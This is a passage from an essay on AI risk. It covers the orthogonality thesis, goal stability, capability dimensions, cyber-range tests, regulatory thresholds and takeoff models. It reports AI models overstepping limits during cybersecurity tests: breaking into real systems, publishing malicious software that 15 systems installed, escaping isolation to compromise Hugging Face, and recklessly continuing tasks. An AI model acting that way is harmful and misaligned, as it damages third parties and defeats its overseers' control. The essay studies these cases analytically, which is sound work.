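He agrees with Müller and Cannon that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake, because it could do any thinking that humans can. He also agrees that it would act on whatever goals it had, since he uses "goal" to mean whatever an AI acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goals, but he disagrees with Müller and Cannon about whether reflection would change them.

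Suppose an AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it evaluates whether to switch to the goal of preserving ecosystems. Its present goal is its only standard for comparing the two, so it picks the one that would lead to more paperclips. If keeping its goal would produce a million paperclips and switching would produce none, it keeps its goal.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* makes a similar argument and concludes that such an agent would never choose to alter its goal. Häggström thinks there are exceptions. In his example, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip within reach. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser rewrites its goal because obeying will lead to more paperclips.

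Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use cases like this to distinguish two versions of the thesis. In the strong version, more or less any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence in every environment. The captured AI is a counterexample. In the weak version, they only have to be compatible in some environment. The argument for existential risk needs a version in between, in which a harmful goal can survive in some environment that people might realistically create, but need not survive in all of them.

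Häggström replies to the AlphaGo+++ list by distinguishing two meanings of "accessible". A thought can be accessible because the system can consider it, or because the system can conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything a human can, including all ten of the supposedly closed thoughts. But greater intelligence can make it harder to conclude that a false claim is true, and Häggström's example is the claim that the Moon is made of green cheese.

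He applies this to the statement that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If "utility" means success at Go, and killing everyone wouldn't change how many games the system wins, the statement is false. If it means pleasure minus suffering, the system could well conclude that the statement is true, but winning at Go gives it no reason to care.

### Can an agent rationally drop its goal?

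Southan, Ward and Semler have since challenged the comparison of goals in Häggström's reply. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), they argue that an agent doesn't act irrationally by abandoning a goal, because it never fails to pursue a goal while it has that goal. Before the agent drops the goal, it hasn't yet failed to achieve it, and afterwards it no longer has any reason to pursue it.

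A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replied with a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she decides not to press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent it.

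The critic seems right about Marian, whose goal is a state of the future. But Häggström's argument also relies on how the agent judges the future. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips can make ten a day for 100 days, or switch now to the goal of baking cakes. If it judges the whole period by its present goal, keeping that goal is worth 1,000 paperclips and switching is worth nothing. If it judges each day by the goal it will have that day, its best plan may be to adopt a goal so easy that it always succeeds.

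Southan said in the discussion that the paper claims only that instrumental rationality isn't enough to make AIs keep their goals, not that AIs will change them. An AI might still keep its goals because of how people built it. The paper's argument weakens Häggström's reply as a claim about every possible rational agent, but it gives no reason to expect that an agent's new goals would be better for people.

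### What if there are moral facts?

Häggström concedes that his reasoning could fail if morality is objective, but any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover the moral truth, and discovering it would have to compel the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

Häggström also admits that his argument is somewhat circular. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, its goal had always been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, rather than simply to maximise them. But this answer assumes that an AI can have simple paperclip maximisation as a stable final goal, which is part of what he is trying to defend.

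Even if Häggström's Tall Order holds, people might not be safe. The true morality might require maximising pleasure, and a superintelligence could then replace humans with matter arranged to produce pleasure more efficiently. Häggström concludes that uncertainty about moral realism lowers the risk but does not eliminate it. For example, if you would otherwise put the risk at 10% but think there is a 20% chance of a moral truth that would stop any superintelligence from harming us, your estimate should fall to 8%.

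The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), thinks this route to safety is weaker than it looks. The route relies on moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging that you ought to do something necessarily gives you some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics leaned towards moral realism and 41% towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung expects realists to be less likely than others to be internalists, which would make the share smaller.

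More importantly, Dung says internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Imagine a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice but feels no pull to follow it. An internalist can accept that such a person exists and say only that the professor's "ought" isn't sincere. Similarly, a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone. Internalism would imply that it hadn't made a genuine moral judgement, but wouldn't rule out the killing.

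### Müller's answers on LessWrong

Müller discussed the paper with readers on LessWrong under the name VCM. One reader pointed out that most people who worry about AI say only that a superintelligence could escape human control, while the singularity claim is that it would. Müller accepted that the stronger claim might not be necessary and that the argument would then be structured differently.

Müller also offered a more formal version of the argument. Its first premise is that if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is out of human control and can have any goals, there is an existential risk. Its second premise is that there is such a prospect. The conclusion is that there is an existential risk. This version is logically valid, so the original objection that the conclusion doesn't follow no longer applies. Müller still doubts that one system can meet both conditions,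 because he thinks a system needs a fairly high degree of generality to threaten humanity, and that this much generality would rule out orthogonality.

When a reader suggested that people revise only their intermediate goals, Müller replied that he and Cannon had "no theory of goals". That is a serious gap, because their evidence against orthogonality is that humans revise their goals. A lawyer who retrains as a nurse may have acquired a new final goal, or she may have wanted to be useful all along and found a better way. If you can always suggest a deeper goal that stayed the same, human behaviour can't count for or against Häggström's view.

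Müller also said that, as he and Cannon interpret it, the orthogonality thesis means that an agent can't consider whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. Few defenders of the thesis would accept this. Dung points out that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence could write the best ethics papers in the world and still have making paperclips as its only final goal.

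### Leaving the frame without changing the goal

A system can leave its frame without changing its final goal. When Omohundro's chess computer starts taking electricity into account, it considers more ways to win, but its goal is still to win. Müller and Cannon's general may give up a battle to win the war. Their other example is an adult who lets a child win at chess so that they both enjoy the game. The adult may have changed goals, or may never have had winning as the final goal.

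Intelligence can be both general and instrumental, although Müller and Cannon treat the two as alternatives. "General" describes how many kinds of situation a system can handle, while "instrumental" describes what its reasoning is for. Yudkowsky's "efficient cross-domain optimisation" combines them.

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Müller and Cannon cite this definition as an example of instrumental intelligence, and Müller again calls it "instrumental" in *Philosophy of AI* (2025). But the phrase "wide range of environments" makes it a definition of breadth too. AlphaGo lacks intelligence in this sense because it handles only one environment, however well it plays.

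If both premises use this sense, the charge of equivocation fails, though either premise could still be false. The singularity claim is then that people could build a system so much better than us at achieving goals in so many real environments that we couldn't control it. The orthogonality thesis is that such a system could have more or less any final goal. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) defend the thesis in much this sense in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, saying that an AGI would use its intelligence to achieve its goals and wouldn't conclude that those goals were pointless.

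Legg and Hutter's formula fits the argument less well than their informal definition does. In the formula, the environment supplies the reward, so a high-scoring agent pursues whatever each environment rewards. An agent that cared only about paperclips might ignore those rewards and score low, however capable it was. To state the orthogonality thesis with the formula, you have to separate an agent's planning ability from its goal and suppose that the same ability could serve a different goal.

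AIXI could in theory combine broad intelligence with a fixed goal, because you can change what counts as reward without changing how it learns and plans. It could predict every argument in a philosophy seminar without being able to revise its own reward. This supports the logical possibility of such a system, but doesn't show that real training methods would produce one.

### Does training separate intelligence from goals?

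Dung's evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its behaviour. Developers can train a system to be very good at maximising almost any reward, including a badly chosen one. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of playing the game as intended. A system's skill seems to be independent of the reward it is trained to maximise, which is roughly what the orthogonality thesis predicts.

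But this evidence comes mostly from narrow tasks. Dung leaves open whether so many different rewards could produce a system that handles a wide range of complex real-world problems, and whether the point holds for other kinds of training. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If this is also true of machines, a system that learned enough about the world might usually acquire some moral sensitivity.

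*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) more directly rejects the separation between intelligence and values. It argues that evolved intelligence is full of values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That is plausible for organisms, but developers don't have to reward an AI for the things that kept our ancestors alive. Even if every intelligence came with some values, they might not include concern for people.

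The forum essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible but doubts that its goal would last. A system that keeps revising its picture of the world has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip. Rivals that directly value intelligence and keeping their options open don't have to do this, so they may outcompete it. The essay adds that its argument doesn't guarantee human-friendly goals. A commenter cited ants as evidence that selection doesn't always favour intelligence. Huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might also beat a few intelligent ones.

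If the essay is right, a superintelligence would be unlikely to fill the world with paperclips, but it might still take resources that people need. The argument for existential risk requires only a realistic chance that a superintelligence would have a goal that conflicts with human survival, so it can hold even if some goals are unstable.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the orthogonality thesis in a form that suits this weaker requirement. In this version, being very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't *guarantee* that a system has any particular final goal, such as human welfare. That would be true even if intelligence made good goals somewhat more likely.

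Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that fears of AI seeking power rest on a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes a version strong enough to support those fears. This objection concerns a different part of the argument for existential risk, and would apply even if everyone agreed on what "intelligence" means.

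## Which kind of capability makes an AI system dangerous

An AI system could do serious harm without being able to end humanity, for example by shutting down a hospital's computers or helping someone make a weapon. People disagree about what kind of capability this takes. Some think great skill in one hazardous field is enough, so the Specialist would be dangerous if it designed toxins instead of chips. Others think a system needs breadth, because serious plans require skills from several fields. Robbing a bank online, for example, takes hacking, a way to move the money, and a cover story for anyone who asks about it.

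Still others argue that AI systems are dangerous when they act autonomously and pursue distant goals. Neither optimisation power nor breadth guarantees these traits. A chess program has great optimisation power within chess but plays only when someone starts a game. The Clerk could do a thousand kinds of work and still stop after each job to wait for instructions.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because people can supply what a system lacks. A criminal using a Specialist that designs toxins brings the goal, the plan and the other skills, so the system needs only depth in toxin design. When nobody intends the harm, the system has to supply much more of this itself. Müller's doubt that a narrow system could threaten humanity applies to a system acting alone, so it doesn't rule out danger from people who misuse narrow systems.

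Specialised biological models are the obvious real example. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on protein models that anyone can download. It found that filtering their training data was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it. It also tested whether general coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to a dangerous specialised model offers little protection, because a general agent can build another one.

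### Four dimensions of an AI agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* helps distinguish these views, because generality is only one of its four dimensions, each scored from 0 to 5. Of the other three, autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is how much an agent can affect its environment, adjusted for how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity is how well an agent can break a goal into parts and balance them.

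| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car is less general than either language model, but it has the highest efficacy because it can run someone over. ChatGPT-3.5 could affect the world only through people who read its answers. A system's breadth is therefore a poor predictor of how much direct harm it can do.

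Generality may be a better guide to how far the harm can spread. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that a highly specialised agent can cause serious problems in its own field but is unlikely to do so across many sectors, whereas a general one can carry risks from one sector to another. That seems right for a self-driving car but is less convincing for a system that specialises in hacking, since hospitals, banks and power stations all depend on computers.

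Efficacy is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor call power. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score an agent's efficacy from a grid of its degree of control and its type of environment, which can be simulated, "mediated", or physical. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people.

A bank's computer network fits none of these categories, because it is neither simulated nor tangible, and a program that breaks into it doesn't need a person to carry out its decisions. The grid also gives complete control of a simulated world the same score as slight control of the physical one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the grid as initial guidance whose weights may need to change, and hacking seems a good reason to change them.

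The choice of dimensions is open to dispute. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) uses five. It leaves out generality and adds learning and "temporal coherence", an agent's ability to stay consistent in its memory, context and intent. Temporal coherence affects how dangerous an agent is, because an agent that forgets its aim after an hour can't carry out a week-long plan. Neither list covers whether an agent's goals are good or bad for people.

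### A network with no planted way in

Hacking is a useful test case because evaluators can build a network and see whether a system breaks into it. Tests of single skills aren't enough, because real attacks chain together dozens of steps and can take human experts days or weeks, according to AISI. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 73% of AISI's expert-level tests of single skills, but completed a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

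That was in April 2026. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a much harder simulated network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI gave it stronger defences than the earlier network and did not deliberately leave a way in. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the network took five months to design, build and secure.

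The models' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, with one more run lost to an unrelated fault. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate under these conditions is probably higher than 78%.

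*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists several conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network's machines had automated protection, but no human or AI was responding to intrusions. One standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

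The Jakarta Post reports that AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". Better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' performance. So the result is a minimum for what the models can do in this setting, but not an estimate of how often they would succeed against a real company.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre drew much the same distinction. According to Help Net Security, he said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

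Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest category, "elite".

### What the accounts of capability make of Zero Energy

Both Astra models are general, so the result may not show that depth in a single field is enough, even though breaking into a network is one kind of task. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of broader improvements in autonomy and programming, rather than a result of deliberate training. If that is right, a developer making those improvements could build a system skilled at hacking without intending to.

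The runs also required sustained work without human guidance. Help Net Security reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The older tests of single skills would not have shown whether a model could keep working for that long.

Optimisation power describes the result poorly, because improbable outcomes can be easy to reach. Recovering a 128-bit secret value scores 128 bits whether the network is Zero Energy or one that is easy to break into. A breadth score is also a poor fit, because breaking into Zero Energy adds only one task to the list. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten components do not include hacking.

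Unlike these two accounts, Chollet's covers how a system gains skill on unfamiliar problems. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, test them, combine what they had learned from different systems and build their own tools, which it had never seen on its earlier networks. This looks like gaining skill on an unfamiliar problem, although the models also started with a great deal of knowledge about security.

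The configuration error fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power, because it gave the models more access without making them more capable. But the models' capability also led to power, because they hacked their way to control that nobody had given them.

### Anthropic's four incidents

AISI kept Zero Energy off the internet, so the models could harm only a fictional company. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In the tests, the models had to find a secret on a fictional target and were told they had no internet access. But a configuration error had left them connected, and they ran without the usual cyber safeguards.

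The four models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one.
- An internal research model concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet, and stopped its attack when it realised that it wasn't.
- Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it.
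- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. According to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, it tried to quit eight times, but another fault prevented it, so it went looking for other ways to finish.

In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it thought this explanation was too generous. It found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

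The best evidence for recklessness comes from experiments in which researchers reran Mythos 5 from chosen points in its record and altered the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model may also have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most of its reruns.

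Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, gave CBS News a different explanation for the Opus 4.6 incident, saying the model was "fundamentally confused about what is happening". Confusion is a lack of capability, so more capable models should be less prone to it. Recklessness depends on how much weight a model gives to harm, and a reckless model can do more damage if it is more capable. The reruns suggest that confusion doesn't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic hadn't yet studied the Opus 4.6 incident in the same depth, so Cappos could be right about that one.

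Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task, so these incidents count against the idea that a system needs its own long-range ambitions to be dangerous. In each run, the model worked towards a modest goal for about 10 to 34 hours. The models needed enough autonomy to work unsupervised for that long, and a connection to something they could damage.

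Breadth also contributed. Mythos 5 needed an account to publish its software, so it looked for money to pay for a service that would help it register one. When that failed, it found a free substitute. This is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence, and it is a difficulty for Drexler's argument that a system with a bounded task would treat extra resources as a drawback. Although the task was bounded, the prompt didn't limit where the model could look for the secret.

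OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a similar case from one of the company's internal tests. Models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target the company.

None of the accounts of capability measures recklessness. When Anthropic recreated a similar situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models could still be better at hacking, because the gap reflects how readily each model takes harmful actions. The comparison is uncertain because the recreation was a simulation, and the newer models acted only after writing that they were in a simulation.

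### Does long-range planning give AI an advantage?

Plans that take years could do more damage than a test that runs for a day. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept that AI may greatly outperform people in many fields, but doubt that it would gain much from planning far ahead. Their main example of a language model is GPT-3, so the essay predates the systems discussed above.

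They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design or a piece of software. A strategy for a company's next decade is long-term, because nobody can be confident that it is good until the company has tried it. Even if someone builds a powerful AI with long-term goals, people would lose control of the world only if that AI could beat people who have powerful short-term AI systems working for them.

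Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one consisting entirely of AI and the other led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They expect the AI engineers to be extremely valuable and an AI chief executive to add little, if anything.

Their main reason is that the world is chaotic in roughly the way weather is. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring today's conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand. Beyond the range of the forecast, a brilliant planner does no better than someone with a good rule of thumb.

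They also cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, chief executives of large firms 0.85 and mayors 0.6. Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the very top of the range if long-range decisions depended mainly on processing information. This argument is weaker than the argument from chaos, because people become mayors or chief executives for many reasons, including ambition and connections, and because, as Yudkowsky told Chollet, we can learn little about other kinds of mind from differences among humans.

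Training a system on long tasks is also difficult when the reward comes only at the end, because the system learns little if it rarely gets there. With a 10% chance of a dead end at each step, it would get through 50 steps about once in 200 attempts. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, and see no reason why such training should consistently produce the same long-term goal.

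One reader replied below the essay that an AI needs only one long-range plan that works, so the essay would have to show that every such plan fails. This is a fair objection to the confident title, but Barak and Edelman claim only that their conclusion is more likely than not. A second reader pointed out that many politicians look no further than the next election, while scientists often work towards distant goals, as the mathematician Richard Hamilton did with a programme that Grigori Perelman later turned into a proof of the Poincaré conjecture. This undermines the Swedish comparison, which treats leadership as long-term work and professions such as medicine as shorter-term.

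A stronger reply is that steering doesn't always require a forecast. A sailor can cross an ocean without knowing next week's weather by adjusting to each day's wind. Suppose two firms start with 20 units of capital each, and the loser of each deal pays the winner one unit. A firm with a 55% chance of winning each deal has about a 98% chance of ending up with all the capital, even if neither firm can see past the next deal.

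Barak and Edelman can answer that the human-led firm would use AI negotiators too, so it needn't lose 55% of the deals. The all-AI firm's only edge would then come from removing the people. That edge could be small if people only set the direction, and large if rivals can act while a person is still reading the proposal.

Zero Energy and the Anthropic incidents don't settle this, because both involved short-term goals in Barak and Edelman's sense. Anyone can check immediately whether a model has found a secret. Barak and Edelman accept that short-term systems can be dangerous and recommend using AI to build more secure computer systems. Zero Energy shows that ordinary hardening may not be enough, though defenders could use the same models to find weaknesses first.

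### What laws and company policies measure

Lawmakers and companies have had to choose definitions while these arguments continue. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines general-purpose models by breadth, as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and this brings extra duties. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also classify general-purpose models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

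California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, relies more on computation. It defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Regulators can apply a threshold like this before anyone has tested the model, but it doesn't measure what the model can do.

AI companies mostly set thresholds for depth of capability in particular hazardous fields. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. This definition requires autonomy as well as skill, so a model that needs an expert's help doesn't meet it. OpenAI said before Astra's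 release that it couldn't rule out this level for the model.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also tracked biological and chemical threats and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's 2025 policy set thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automating AI research, but had no formal threshold for hacking. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covered weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research, with a separate approach to misaligned systems. All three companies included AI research because it could contribute to a fast takeoff.

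Each approach has gaps, and each can also catch systems that pose little danger.

| Definition | A system it could miss | A system it could catch needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose model | A specialist that designs dangerous proteins | The Clerk |
| California frontier model | An expert hacker trained with fewer calculations | A mediocre chatbot trained very wastefully |
| OpenAI's Critical level for hacking | A system that breaks into thousands of poorly defended networks | A tool that only checks offline copies of its owner's software |
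| Anthropic's 2025 thresholds | A specialist hacker | A system that automates research but needs approval for every experiment |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 thresholds | An agent that combines skills just below every threshold | A very persuasive system that only writes anti-smoking leaflets |

Some of these errors are more serious than others. The EU's basic duties for a general-purpose model are fairly light, so including the Clerk does little harm, and OpenAI's lower "High" level might cover the system that attacks poorly defended networks. The agent just below every threshold is harder to deal with. If danger comes from combining fields, testing each field separately will miss it, however carefully the company sets each threshold.

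In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered alignment as well as capability to assess whether the model's autonomous actions could contribute to serious harm later. It found that the model seemed better aligned than any the company had released before, but that its skill in software and cybersecurity made it more capable of working around restrictions. A model can therefore misbehave less often and still be harder to contain when it does.

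A good assessment can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing agents regularly for each deployment, because new tools, memory or access can change an agent's profile. In Anthropic's incidents, the configuration error raised the models' efficacy while their training computation, breadth and hacking skill stayed the same. Reassessment would have helped only if someone had checked the connection instead of relying on the test's description of it.

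## Fast takeoff if intelligence is optimisation power

People have less time to respond to a dangerous capability if it arrives within months. I. J. Good expected rapid progress because intelligent machines would design more intelligent machines, and defining intelligence as optimisation power makes his argument easy to state. Almost no possible programs are good AI systems, and even fewer are better than the best existing one. Finding one of those few is an optimisation problem, so a system with more optimisation power should find a better design. The new system would then have more optimisation power for designing the next one.

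The loop works only if the optimisation power applies to AI design. The Specialist's 200 bits wouldn't start it, because they are all in chip layout.

Yudkowsky contrasts this loop with earlier history in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (Read the Sequences). Natural selection produced cats, but cats don't change how natural selection works. People invented writing and science, but their brains still have the same parts as the first farmers' brains. In both cases the products improved while the optimiser behind them stayed almost the same. Progress sped up after each of the few exceptions, such as the evolution of sex.

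An AI that could rewrite all of its own code would have no fixed part of this kind. Yudkowsky therefore thinks it is a mistake to extend a graph of past progress over time. He would plot the optimisation power put in against the quality of the resulting product. If the product is the optimiser, the same curve can lead to much faster growth over time. A weak AI would still fail to improve itself, just as a chimpanzee couldn't rewrite its own brain.

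### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposes a simple equation for this kind of growth:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

By "optimisation power" Bostrom means design effort, weighted by its quality. It is an input, more like hours of skilled work per week, whereas Yudkowsky's bits measure how rare a result is. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. *What is optimization power, formally?* objects that the closest Bostrom comes to defining optimisation power is in terms of recalcitrance and the rate of change, which is circular. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that none of the three quantities has a unit.

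Even so, the equation shows how much the speed of takeoff depends on recalcitrance. Suppose the AI does all the research on itself, so that optimisation power equals aI, where I is the AI's intelligence and a is a constant. Let k be another constant.

- If recalcitrance is constant at k, then dI/dt = (a/k)I. Intelligence grows in proportion to itself, which is exponential growth.
- If recalcitrance is kI, the two I's cancel and dI/dt = a/k. Growth is linear.
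- If recalcitrance is k/I, then dI/dt = (a/k)I². The solution is I = I₀/(1 − aI₀t/k), where I₀ is the starting level. It becomes infinite at time k/(aI₀).

Here is what happens if intelligence starts at 1 and grows at an initial rate of 10% a year.

| Years | Constant recalcitrance | Proportional to I | Proportional to 1/I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 1.90 | 10 |
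| 9.9 | 2.69 | 1.99 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 2.00 | Infinite |

The three cases are almost identical after a year, so they would be hard to tell apart from early measurements. Constant recalcitrance is also a borderline case, because growth becomes infinite in finite time if recalcitrance falls as any power of I, even a small one, and is slower than exponential if it rises as any power of I.

Bostrom's example uses the third case. He supposes that human designers working at a constant rate double a system's capacity every 18 months. The same effort then adds more capacity with each doubling, so recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I. He then supposes that the system starts contributing as much effort as the designers, and that its contribution grows with its intelligence. Its intelligence would double in about 7.5 months, reach a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and become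 infinite at month 18. Thorstad cites these figures to show how strong the assumption is.

Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the model must fail before it reaches infinity. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model with the same kind of growth that predicted an infinite human population by 2026, but population growth slowed.

Benthall argues that recalcitrance could rise with intelligence, because a system would make the easiest improvements first. He also argues that self-modification can improve prediction only so far. A system can't improve on perfectly accurate calculation or run faster than its hardware allows, and it has to get new data from the world. These limits are real, but that doesn't mean current systems are near them, and Benthall says his argument isn't decisive.

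### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asks how much cognitive ability you get back when you invest it in improving cognitive ability. He illustrates the question with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes.

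The neutron level grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each cycle takes as well as on the return. An AI that improves its own code could use the gain to make further improvements within hours, while one that needs a new chip factory would have to wait years.

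Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI:

- With k below 1, improvement fizzles out. A million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one.
- With k slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy gradually. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who predicted that the economy would double in somewhere between a month and a year.
- With k far above 1 and short cycles, there is an intelligence explosion.

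The usual argument for a fizzle is that each gain in performance takes exponentially more work. If 1,000 units of work produced a gain of log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 units, then adding that gain to the original work would produce log₂ 1,010, or about 9.98, so reinvesting the gain would add almost nothing.

Yudkowsky replies that human evolution doesn't look like this. It didn't take natural selection ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also argues from brain size. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation had let it do the same work with 5% less energy. If extra thinking had been of little use, selection would have favoured a smaller brain, and the saved energy would have gone to something else, such as the immune system. But our ancestors' brains grew, and ours are about four times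 the size of a chimpanzee's, so better mental algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

His third argument is that evolution would soon have stalled if each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller advantage than the last. Even a mutation that makes its carriers 3% fitter has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a whole population, and in a population of 500,000 it takes about 875 generations to do so.

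This is reasonable evidence against steeply diminishing returns over the range that human evolution covered. But fitness isn't the same as intelligence, and Yudkowsky accepts that competition for mates could have disproportionately rewarded small mental advantages. Selection for intelligence may also have become stronger over time, which would make the later steps look easier than they were. The evidence also covers only the change from ape-like ancestors to humans, while an intelligence explosion would have to go much further.

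If the returns held up, Yudkowsky would expect an AI to progress much faster than evolution did. Natural selection applied roughly constant optimisation pressure from outside, whereas an AI improving itself would apply more as it became more capable. Engineers can also plan several steps ahead, which natural selection can't.

Yudkowsky also doubts that "efficient cross-domain optimisation" is the right definition for studying takeoff. He devised it for other work, and the rarity of a good outcome, which the definition uses to measure intelligence, has little direct connection to most of what historical records contain. He suggests reasoning about observable forms of growth instead. That seems wise, but it leaves the definition to explain why there might be a feedback loop, without measuring its strength.

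### The proportionality thesis

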